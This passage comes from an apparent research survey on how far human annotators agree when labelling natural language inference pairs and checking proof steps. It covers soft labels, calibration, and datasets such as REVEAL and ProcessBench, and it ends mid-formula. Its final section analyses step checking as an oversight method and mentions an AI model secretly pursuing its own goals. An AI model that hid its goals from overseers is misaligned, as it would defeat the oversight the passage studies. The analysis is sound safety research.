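Two pairs would both get an average rating of about 50%, but for different reasons. In the first, the premise is that someone tossed a coin and the hypothesis is that it landed heads. Each reader would choose the middle of the scale. In the second, which is from AmbiEnt, the premise is that a wedding was planned in March for "next December" and the hypothesis is that the wedding will be next year. Readers who take "next December" to mean the coming one would choose 0%, and the others would choose 100%.

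Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, call these two kinds of case true neutral, where there is no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and conflicting neutral, where there are strong reasons for both. They criticise the uncertain NLI dataset for publishing only averages, because a score near 0.5 may come from two workers who both chose the middle or from two who chose opposite ends.

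Nighojkar and colleagues also argue that workers didn't know where to put neutral pairs. The ends of the slider were labelled "impossible" and "very likely", and workers weren't told what to do when the premise merely gave no support. Scores for neutral pairs cluster both near zero and around the middle, which Nighojkar and colleagues take as a sign of confusion. Some of the low scores are reasonable, however. One pair scores 0.01 for the hypothesis that a singer performing on stage is on *American Idol*. The premise doesn't rule this out, but few singers on a stage are on that programme. It is harder to defend the score of 0.88 for a pair whose premise describes a woman sitting on a ledge and whose hypothesis is that a man sits on a ledge. Four of the five SNLI annotators labelled that pair a contradiction.

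The middle of a scale can also mean different things in different studies. On Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider, it meant that the premise left the hypothesis open, as a premise about a woman on a beach leaves open whether she has brown hair. On a probability scale, the rating for that hypothesis should instead reflect how common brown hair is.

Nighojkar and colleagues tested their distinction between two kinds of neutral by training five small language models to choose among four labels. The models did better when the fourth label separated neutral pairs with high agreement from those with low agreement than when it covered every disputed pair. They also did better when it divided entailments or contradictions in the same way, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a catch-all "disagreement" label than for two kinds of neutral. Votes are also an imperfect guide to the distinction.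 For example, three votes for neutral and two for entailment count as low agreement, although nobody thought the hypothesis was false.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping every checker's rating and explaining what the middle of the scale means.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Label distributions are useful only if they can be compared, for example by their entropy. Suppose that 60% of annotators choose entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction. With natural logarithms, the three labels contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.90 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The maximum with three labels is 1.10 nats.

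Now suppose that a model gives the same labels probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. An accuracy test counts this as correct because entailment comes first in both distributions. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's distribution q fits the human distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. In the example, this is

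0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.08) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.02) ≈ 0.31 nats.

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. It is infinite if the model gives no probability to a label that somebody chose. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping p and q in the example gives 0.23.

A model can match the entropy of human labels without matching their distribution. Suppose 60% of annotators chose entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction. A model that gave contradiction 60%, neutral 30% and entailment 10% would have the same entropy but favour the wrong answer.

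### Training on soft labels

Developers usually train a model on the majority label, which in the example sets a target of 100% for entailment, so training would push the model's 90% higher. With soft labels, the target is the human distribution. Training reduces the KL divergence, so it would lower the 90% towards 60%.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared the two methods on ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 labels per pair. Kohli trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 pairs and tested it on 467 others. Besides KL divergence, Kohli measured entropy correlation, which is higher when the model is more uncertain about pairs that divided people more. It would be 1 if the model's entropy rose in exact proportion to the annotators'.

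| Training target | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed label, best result on each measure | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Distribution of 100 labels | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The middle row shows label smoothing, an alternative to soft labels that needs only the majority label. It takes some probability from that label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With a smoothing of 0.3, every target becomes 80/10/10. This makes the model less overconfident on average, but it can't teach the model which pairs are disputed, because every pair gets the same uncertainty. Soft labels hardly changed the accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss their benefit.

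### Why ordinary calibration misleads

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Researchers often judge language models similarly, counting a prediction as correct if it matches the majority label. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by the model's confidence in its top label and compares accuracy with average confidence in each group b:

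ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in the group and N the total.

If every pair in a test set splits annotators 60/30/10 and a model predicts this split exactly, its top label always matches the majority. Its accuracy is then 100%, but its confidence is only 60%. The resulting calibration error of 0.40 is very poor, even though the model predicts the distribution of human labels perfectly.

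Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this happens with real data. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, they scored an "oracle" whose predictions were the human proportions. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, a language model trained on majority labels. A standard correction that softens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03 but barely brought its predictions closer to the human distributions.

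Baan and colleagues measured that closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance between 60/30/10 and 90/8/2 is (0.30 + 0.22 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.30. RoBERTa's average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing a model's distribution with the human distribution on each pair, which requires many labels per pair.

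Ordinary calibration still makes sense if the aim is to predict the majority vote. In the imagined test set, a model that gave entailment a probability of 100% would predict every vote correctly. But it would be a mistake to read that probability as the share of people who would agree.

### Whether language models predict human distributions

In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether BERT's probabilities matched the spread of human answers, using only pairs for which BERT's top label agreed with both the original label and the majority of their new ratings. Even on these pairs, the cross-entropy between BERT's probabilities and the human labels was 0.37, whereas 0.03 would be expected if the labels had been drawn from BERT's own distribution. These figures look like KL divergences, since cross-entropy normally includes the entropy of the labels. BERT's uncertainty depended more on the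 dataset than on the pair. It spread its probability over several labels for nearly all the RTE pairs but usually concentrated it on one label for SNLI pairs.

Later models are far better at language tasks in general, but the evidence on whether they reproduce human label distributions is mixed. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact instructions that human annotators had received and treated each output as one participant's response. They varied the outputs by changing the generation settings, using models of different sizes from the same family, and combining unrelated models. Some of the resulting label distributions were similar to human ones, but the models also made idiosyncratic judgments and disagreed in different patterns from people. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can't simply replace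 human annotators.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put a number on the shortfall. If m annotators drawn at random label a pair, the expected squared error of their proportions is J/m, where

J = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

For a 60/30/10 split, J is 0.54. The model that predicts 90/8/2 has a squared error of 0.145, so its prediction is worth 0.54 / 0.145, or about 3.7 random human labels. Li and colleagues did this calculation for a panel of 32 models, each choosing one label per pair. The panel was worth about 2.3 human labels on the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI and 3.8 on the SNLI part. They estimate that adding more similar models would raise these figures to at most 2.4 and 4.0, because the models tend to err in the same direction and averaging doesn't cancel shared errors.

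This is consistent with Kulmizev and colleagues' result, since three or four human labels also resemble the full distribution on average. But it suggests a developer could learn as much about how people would divide on a step from four people as from 32 models.

Panels do worst where people disagree most. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average total variation distance of 0.19 for the third of ChaosNLI pairs with the least human disagreement and 0.35 for the third with the most. Part of this rise is unavoidable with nine votes. Nine randomly drawn people would have an average distance of about 0.17 on a pair whose labels split 60/30/10, but almost none on a unanimous pair. The rest of the rise fits the paper's explanation that the models tend to choose the same label.

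Letting a model reason before it answers has inconsistent effects. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. After reasoning, the models' probabilities were closer to the human distributions in 12 of 14 comparisons on SNLI and MultiNLI, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell for five of the seven models.

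The researchers then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On MultiNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, while the choice of model explained 83%. So the reasoning largely determined the top answer, while the probabilities of the other answers depended mainly on the model that read it.

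*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models predicted disagreement worse when they used reasoning learned from tasks with checkable answers. Training that rewards a single correct answer could plausibly teach a model to ignore alternatives that people take seriously. By contrast, simple step-by-step prompting helped models trained on human feedback. The two studies used different tasks and comparisons, so it is still unclear whether reasoning helps in general.

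*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that experts can disagree about inferences even in mathematical writing, and that models' labels vary less than people's.

### Predicting particular annotators

Models do better when they have examples from the people whose answers they must predict. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which included the 500 pairs from VariErr. Teams could predict the distribution of labels, the choices of each of the four annotators, or both. A perfect score on either task is zero.

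| System | Distance from the human distribution | Error rate for individual annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| twinhter, the best on both tasks | 0.233 | 0.124 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 0.595 | 0.345 |
| Random answers | 0.676 | 0.497 |

The winning team used a BERT-based model that learned from each annotator's labels separately. The leading teams across all the competition's datasets first predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution. This supports the earlier finding that annotators have lasting habits. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show that a model could predict a new annotator's labels.

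Explanations may reduce the number of human labels needed. Peng (2025), in *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference*, reports that a few human explanations brought models' label distributions closer to those of 100 annotators. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, tested model-written explanations. According to Peng's summary, these worked about as well when the researchers selected them to match labels that people had chosen. The improvement was small when the researchers used one explanation for each possible label, without human labels to guide the selection. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from knowing which labels people found defensible.

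### How many annotators are enough

Collecting 100 labels for every pair is expensive. To find out how many are needed, Kohli retrained the model on labels from smaller random groups of the ChaosNLI annotators. For each group size, the table gives the improvement over majority-label training as a share of the improvement achieved with 100 annotators.

| Annotators per pair | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
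| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About 10 annotators are therefore enough for a model to match the distributions nearly as well as it can with 100, but it needs 20 to 50 to learn which pairs are disputed. The same pattern appeared in a dataset of conversations rated for safety, where three annotators were enough for 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of that in entropy correlation.

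The difference arises because a few labels are usually enough to identify the most popular answer but give little information about the rarer ones. If people split 60/30/10 on a pair, three random annotators will all give the same label 24% of the time (0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³), making the pair look undisputed. With ten annotators, this happens less than 1% of the time.

Kohli's figures apply to training a model on about 2,000 pairs, where sampling errors on individual pairs partly cancel. For a single step, ten checkers give only a rough estimate of the split. If 60% of all checkers would accept the step, the share who accept it in a random sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a result anywhere from 30% to 90% would be unsurprising. The standard error falls to about 11 points with 20 checkers and 5 points with 100.

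Even with 100 labels per pair, the entropy correlation was only 0.65, so the trained model would still miss many disputed pairs. The pairs all came from ChaosNLI, so they were unusually contentious. A developer whose steps are mostly clear might do better to collect a few labels on many steps and add more only where the first ones disagree, though Kohli didn't test this.

### The case against distributions

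A distribution of labels includes annotators' mistakes along with their legitimate disagreements. On a pair with only one defensible label, an 8% error rate divided evenly between the other two labels produces a 92/4/4 distribution, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. That is more than a third of the entropy of the 60/30/10 split. In VariErr, annotators rejected about 15% of the labels on a second look. Soft-label training on the original labels would teach a model to reproduce those errors as if they were reasonable readings.

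The proportions also depend on who answers. Most New Zealanders would accept the step that requires knowing where Tauranga is, and most people elsewhere would not. A developer could get almost any split by changing the mix of the two groups. Kohli tested the model against annotators whose labels it hadn't seen, and soft labels kept their advantage, but those annotators came from the same pool of crowd workers. A distribution from such a pool is a poor guide to how mathematicians or trademark lawyers would judge a step.

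A distribution of labels does not show why people disagree. An ambiguous word, a missing premise and different standards for "follows" can all produce a 60/30/10 split, but they need different corrections.

Finally, someone still has to decide whether to accept the inference. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend passing the uncertainty on and leaving that decision to whoever uses the inference. This keeps information that a majority vote would discard, but it assumes that models should predict the human distribution. That may be the wrong target for certifying a step, because the majority can be wrong about whether the step is valid. The hypothesis that added "said the report" received 97 of 100 votes. A model that predicted those votes perfectly would give the step 97%, and the unsupported addition would pass into the rest of the argument.

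## How far people agree when they check the steps of a written proof

Most of the labels discussed so far were for isolated pairs of sentences. Someone checking a whole argument has more context, because the earlier steps show what the writer is talking about. But a step's premise may be several sentences back, and the step may depend on an earlier mistake. A few research groups have had several people check the same steps, which shows how often they agree.

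### Five annotators per step

The most direct evidence comes from REVEAL, a dataset of 1,226 short answers that language models wrote one step at a time. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe how they built it. They took the questions from four collections, including one about sport and one that asks for rough numerical estimates. They trained a pool of 13 annotators over three pilot rounds, and five people judged each answer. (The researchers supplied about 5% of the labels themselves.)

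Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check facts and logic in separate tasks because they thought that the two kinds of checking interfere with each other. In the logic task, annotators assumed that every stated fact was correct. One example answer gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion counts as logically correct, although the figure for Texas is wrong. In the fact-checking task, annotators compared each factual claim with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and decided whether a paragraph supported the claim fully or partly, contradicted it, or gave it no support.

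In REVEAL, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for logical steps and 0.49 for factual ones. Both are well below the 0.7 that SNLI's crowd workers reached, though those workers used three labels about equally often, which makes a high alpha easier to get. In REVEAL, by contrast, a majority of annotators accepted 87.5% of the logical steps in the answers that the researchers kept for testing programs.

One can estimate from these figures how often a second checker would confirm a rejection. If two checkers each reject a share r of all steps, and their agreement corrected for chance is κ (or alpha), then the probability that one of them rejects a step that the other has rejected is

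r + κ(1 − r).

With r = 0.125 and an alpha of 0.46, this is 0.53. The two checkers would give the same verdict on about 88% of all steps, but when one of them rejected a step, the other would accept it nearly half the time. A developer uses checkers mainly to catch bad steps, so the second result matters more. (Both are rough, because the rejection rate leaves out the most disputed answers.)

### The answers that REVEAL set aside

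Jacovi and colleagues moved 224 answers, or 18%, into a separate file because each had at least one step on which no three annotators agreed. They found 52 such steps (about 3%) in the logic task and 199 (about 8%) in the factual task.

The figure for logic understates the disagreement. Annotators could only call an inference correct or incorrect, so whenever all five gave a verdict, at least three gave the same one, and even a three-to-two split counts as settled. The 52 disputed steps must have had fewer than five verdicts, perhaps because some annotators thought the step was irrelevant or contained no inference.

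The researchers read the disputed steps and the annotators' comments, and listed possible causes of the disagreement. Disagreement over a single step can have several causes.

| Possible cause | Logical steps | Factual steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation or units | 42% | – |
| Unclear reference | 31% | 13% |
| Invalid inference in an earlier step | 29% | 1% |
| Dispute about relevance | 23% | – |
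| World knowledge | 15% | 26% |
| Specialised knowledge | 8% | 13% |
| Meaning of the labels | – | 24% |
| Claim not hedged enough | – | 13% |

Calculation may come first because checkers have to decide whether it was the right calculation as well as whether the arithmetic is correct. One of the paper's illustrations estimates the total of all salaries in the United States by multiplying income per head, $63,051, by 123 million full-time employees. The multiplication is right, but income per head is an average over the whole population, including children, so the result isn't total salaries. The paper lists this answer as correct. A checker who only redoes the multiplication will accept the step and so disagree with one who also checks what the numbers stand for.

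The wording of the question may have added to the disagreement. The paper defines a correct logical step as one that can be inferred from the previous steps, but the question on the form was whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps". A neutral hypothesis is consistent with its premise but doesn't follow from it. Most annotators probably understood what the researchers meant, because the answer options mentioned a "correct inference". But anyone who took the question literally would have accepted more steps.

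Jacovi and colleagues suspect that better instructions would have prevented some disputes, especially instructions about when to use world knowledge and how to tell the factual labels apart. They also suggest recruiting annotators who know the subject. Neither measure would help much with unclear references, which the writer has to fix.

They tested automatic checkers only on the remaining answers, since one can't score a program against a verdict that people never reached. Like the RTE organisers' removal of disputed pairs, this makes the benchmark less ambiguous than the real task, because a developer who has people check a real proof can't leave out its difficult steps.

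### Steps that depend on an earlier mistake

In REVEAL, more than a quarter of the disputed logical steps came after an invalid inference. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, explain why such steps are hard to judge. If a solution wrongly computes x = 2 when x is 3, the next lines may follow every rule of algebra and still be about the wrong number. Step-labelled datasets treat these lines in three ways:

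- REVEAL leaves the logical correctness of a step undefined if it follows an incorrect logical step.
- ProcessBench asks only for the first wrong step.
- Hard2Verify, a set of olympiad proofs written by AI models, counts every step that relies on an error as incorrect.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count a step as incorrect if it relies on an earlier error. In their example, the first step is 1 + 1 = 3 and the second adds 5 to get 8, so both count as incorrect, although the second addition is right. They took the rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks.

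The choice of rule can greatly change the measured agreement. Suppose each step of a ten-step proof relies on the one before, and two checkers disagree only about whether the third step follows. Under the Hard2Verify rule, the checker who rejects that step must also reject the seven after it, so the two agree on 20% of the steps. If they judge each inference separately, they agree on 90%. A developer who wants to know where an argument goes wrong should therefore ask about each inference separately. Agreement figures from datasets with different rules aren't directly comparable.

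### Thirty conditions for a good step

Earlier collections of entailment-tree steps mostly asked annotators whether the reasoning went wrong and let them decide how strict to be. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) tried to replace that judgment with written criteria. They adapted the criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, where a standard test is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

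Their dataset, RDTE, has about 1,000 steps that language models proposed while answering questions about school science or facts in Wikipedia. Each step has two or three premises. Annotators gave four kinds of score, all from 1 to 5:

| Score | What the annotator judges |
| --- | --- |
| Factuality | Whether the premise is true (science questions only) |
| Relevance | Whether the premise, taken alone, makes a difference to the conclusion |
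| Redundancy | Whether the premise adds anything to the others (5 means entirely new information) |
| Sufficiency | Whether the premises together adequately support the conclusion |

The first three scores apply to each premise and the fourth to the whole step. More than 30 written conditions guide or limit the sufficiency score. A step gets at most 2 if it contains any logical error or if a premise merely restates the conclusion. It gets at most 3 if it leaves out something that a ten-year-old wouldn't work out, but it can get a 4 if a ten-year-old would supply the missing fact. Weir and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as entailment, so a step with a missing fact could count only if a ten-year-old would supply that fact.

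One of their published examples concerns the conclusion that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide.

| Premise | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The Grand Canyon is a landscape. | 5 | 3 | 5 |

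The step gets 2 for sufficiency, because nothing in the premises links erosion to the widening. The low score seems right, but the published explanation attributes it to missing information combined with a redundant premise, while in the table the third premise has a 5 for redundancy and loses points only for relevance. Another condition also leads to a 2, because it limits the score of any step whose conclusion assumes an effect without linking it to the cause. An annotator who overlooked that condition could reasonably have given a 3. The people who wrote the rules therefore applied them slightly inconsistently in an example they chose to publish.

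Annotators still agreed more often than in the two earlier datasets that Weir and colleagues used for comparison.

| Dataset | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RDTE | 79% | 0.53 |
| Steps generated by the Entailer system | 70% | 0.34 |
| Steps generated by GPT-3 | 61% | 0.31 |

The gain of nine percentage points over the better of the two doesn't measure the effect of the rules alone. Four of the paper's authors did all the annotation, after working out the conditions together on practice examples. One of them judged every step, so each comparison involved that person. The steps also differed, since most of those in the earlier datasets are labeled "entailment" but only 27% of those in RDTE are. Isolating the effect of the rules would require giving the same steps to new annotators, some with the rules and some without.

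Weir and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the remaining disagreements to human error, such as failing to notice a flaw or overlooking a condition, which is easy to do when there are more than 30. The rules also changed what counts as an error. Insisting on an obvious missing fact would be a defensible standard without the condition about ten-year-olds, but under that condition it is a mistake that annotators can identify and resolve by discussion.

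A developer would probably have to write new rules for each subject. Weir and colleagues used somewhat different lists for science and Wikipedia questions, and discussed at length what should count as sufficient in each.

### Guidelines that careful students read differently

Instructions that seem clear to the people who wrote them can still leave room for disagreement. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) had 12 graduate students in computer science and linguistics judge 224 pairs of simple sentences from the SICK collection, adapted from picture captions. The students were under no pressure to label quickly for money. Three students judged each pair in each direction and gave reasons for their labels.

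Under the guidelines, annotators had to treat the premise as the caption of a picture and as everything they knew about the scene. If both sentences mentioned a man in red pants, they were to assume he was the same man. The guidelines also included rules for some vague cases. For example, "a huge stick" contradicts "a small stick", even though a stick that is huge for a child might be ordinary for an adult.

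Average agreement was 73%, with a kappa of 0.64. The researchers then marked features they suspected of causing trouble and compared agreement on pairs with and without them.

| Feature | Agreement with the feature | Agreement without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to tell whether both sentences concern the same thing | 62% | 77% |
| A loosely defined word | 60% | 77% |
| Negation in the premise | 89% | 71% |

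Kalouli and colleagues had noticed the first two patterns before they marked the features, so those differences may be somewhat exaggerated. They had expected negation to cause disagreement too. They attribute the opposite result to their material, where negation mostly appears in clear contrasts such as "Nobody is holding a hedgehog" and "Someone is holding a hedgehog."

Agreement also depended on the direction of the inference. All 12 students accepted that a dog sprinting in the water is running in the water. Three accepted the reverse, that a running dog is sprinting, and nine chose neutral. Across the set, agreement was 81% for the direction the researchers considered easier and 58% for the harder one. A prover can therefore make a step less contentious by moving from a specific description to a general one, provided the argument doesn't need the specific claim.

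Kalouli and colleagues think guidelines could help with loosely defined words by telling annotators to be strict or lenient, or by giving them a dictionary, but they doubt that guidelines can remove the effect of direction. Some students also disregarded a rule that the researchers considered clear. In one pair, the premise describes two sumo wrestlers fighting, and the hypothesis is that a man is riding a water toy. The correct label under the guidelines was "neutral" because the premise contains no information about the toy, but the pair received the label "contradiction" with the comment that the subjects and activities were completely different.

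### Agreement among mathematicians

Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, even though they share definitions and train for years in what counts as a proof. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 research-active mathematicians about whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, which suggests that the disagreement reflected different standards between the two groups, not just carelessness.

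The mathematicians who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they could point to a particular flaw, while the others had only failed to find one. If step checkers behave the same way, a developer who gives more weight to confident verdicts will reject more steps.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians reached a strong consensus about typical proofs that used standard methods, but split over one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. Many knew that colleagues might disagree with them about those two. A developer could probably avoid some disputes by having the prover write in a conventional style.

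*Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, by Inglis and Aberdein, reports widespread disagreement among mathematicians about a single proof's beauty, intricacy, usefulness and precision. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians, whose evaluations of the same argument depended on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written it. Nine people are too few to estimate the size of this effect, but a developer can avoid it by telling every checker the same thing about a proof's origin.

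### Finding the first wrong step

The experts who built ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics, and each named the first wrong step in a solution or reported that there was none. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, until three had given the same answer. The table shows how often the first three agreed.

| Problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
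| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (mostly competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the 3,400 solutions in the final dataset. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because no three of the five experts agreed. When the discarded solutions are included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46%.

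The task is stricter than a yes-or-no verdict, since experts who agree that a solution is wrong may still name different steps. But the researchers helped the experts by giving them reference solutions, because they had hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. People who check a proof of a new result won't have a reference solution.

*LSR-Ben (2026)* used a similar procedure for logical and scientific reasoning and discarded about 15% of its material. It kept a solution if a majority of three annotators agreed, whereas ProcessBench required three matching answers, so its lower discard rate doesn't show that its annotators agreed more.

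Other projects let the checker record doubt. In PRM800K, a large set of step labels for mathematical solutions, annotators could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes "neutral" as a label for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion, or one that is subtly misleading. The researchers could decide later whether to treat those steps as good or bad. The label marks some borderline steps, but it mixes doubts about whether a step follows with doubts about whether it helps.

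Checkers may not often use an option to mark their verdicts as uncertain. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus (2025)* labelled whole AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect, and they marked their verdict as uncertain for fewer than 3% of the proofs. This figure doesn't measure disagreement, since a judge can be certain of a verdict that another judge would reject.

### Closed questions and repeated review

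Agreement can be much higher than in REVEAL when the task is narrower. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for annotators who checked 2,044 steps of reasoning about a given text. The annotators worked in two pairs, and both members of a pair labelled the same steps independently. A step passed only if everything it claimed was in the text or followed logically from it.

This standard forbids outside knowledge, and the researchers avoided questions that need complex arithmetic, which removes two of the main causes of trouble in REVEAL. They also used a program to filter the two collections of exam questions, removing 65% of one and 52% of the other because the passage alone didn't settle the answer. The annotators decided whether each piece of reasoning was suitable before labelling it. The test was harder than usual in one respect, because the researchers chose reasoning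 on which three language models had disagreed.

Part of the difference between 0.82 and 0.46 comes from how often the annotators rejected steps. In GRACE, between 29% and 49% of the steps were faulty, depending on the source. If the overall share was about 40%, a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to raw agreement of about 91%, only a little above the estimate of 88% for REVEAL. But the GRACE annotators agreed much more on which steps were faulty. By the earlier formula, a second GRACE annotator would confirm about 89% of a colleague's rejections, compared with 53% in REVEAL.

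Pandit and colleagues used one round of annotation and three rounds of review to reach a single verdict on each of 1,860 proof steps in Hard2Verify. The proofs came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators could use reference solutions, the internet, mathematical software and language models.

The annotators' instructions covered some typical gaps in proofs. If a step cited a theorem, the annotator had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held and that the step applied it correctly. If a step said that a second case was similar to the first, the annotator had to check that the same reasoning worked there. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an equation held in general but had proved it only for a single value. A small language model accepted the step, but the human annotators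 rejected it.

This process took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. The final labels are probably much better than one person's first impression. But the reviews were meant to resolve disagreements, so the final labels don't show how often the reviewers disagreed with the first annotator.

### When checkers agree on a wrong verdict

All these agreement figures measure reliability, which is how consistently people reach the same verdict. Researchers who study measurement distinguish it from validity, which in this sense means that the verdict captures what it is supposed to capture. (The logical validity of a step is a separate idea.)

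If each step has one right verdict, then whenever two checkers disagree, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least D/2, where D is the share of steps on which they disagree. The 21% disagreement in RDTE implies an average error rate of at least 10.5%. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, because checkers can make the same mistakes.

ProcessBench contains some evidence that experts can agree and still miss an error. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly olympiad problems, the experts agreed that a solution had no error although its final answer differed from the reference answer. Unless the reference was wrong, they had all missed something. Comparing final answers can't reveal a missed error in a solution that ends with the right answer, and such solutions often have errors. The experts found a faulty step in 52% of the Omni-MATH solutions with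 correct final answers. The number of errors they missed in the others is unknown.

People can also agree with each other while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Kalouli and colleagues warn that annotators may reach acceptable agreement on labels that the guidelines never intended. They found the confusion between contradiction and neutral only because the students had explained their choices. The students' labels differed from the original SICK labels in 17% of cases, and agreement figures alone couldn't show which set was closer to the intended meaning.

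Strict rules create a similar risk if they were written for another purpose. Under the RDTE rules, a step with a false premise gets a 3 even if the conclusion would follow from it, and a step that restates its conclusion as a premise gets at most a 2, though both steps can be strictly valid. The rules suit Weir and colleagues, whose program searches for proofs and shouldn't spend time on false or repeated claims. But a developer who has other people check the premises, and only wants to know whether the conclusion follows, would get consistent verdicts that are wrong for that purpose.

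To measure how often checkers are right, a developer needs steps already known to be correct or incorrect. One method is to plant errors in correct solutions, so that the location of each error is known in advance. PRMBench, a test for automatic checkers, contains errors planted this way with the help of a language model. Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own, so a checker who finds nearly all the planted errors may still miss the errors in a real proof.

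## What disagreement does to step checking as an oversight signal

Even if a developer knows how often individual checkers are right, two questions remain: whether several verdicts on a step are better than one, and whether good verdicts on the steps add up to a good argument. Written out, the case for step checking has five premises:

1. Each step is small enough for a person to judge.
2. The checkers use the same standard for what "follows" means.
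3. Their errors are independent, so one checker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
4. Pooling the verdicts on a step removes the errors.
5. If the pooled verdicts accept every step, the whole argument is acceptable.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the general aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. The fifth premise needs a fixed standard for what "follows" means, because steps that people accepted in different senses of the word don't combine into one argument. Disagreement among checkers is mainly evidence about premises 2 to 4.

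### Whether checkers share a standard

Checkers don't share a standard unless somebody gives them one, and even then they may apply it differently. Pure and applied mathematicians judged the same calculus proof differently, and RDTE's annotators disagreed at times despite having a long list of written rules.

Rules of this kind do not work for some questions. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that current oversight proposals assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. As a counterexample, they give the question of how much evidence an experiment on one AI model provides about whether its successor is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this question, however small it looks. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting up a task is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

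### Pooling independent errors

Suppose each checker accepts a bad step with probability 0.3 and a good step with probability 0.8, and that checkers err independently. If p is the probability that one checker accepts, a majority of five accepts with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

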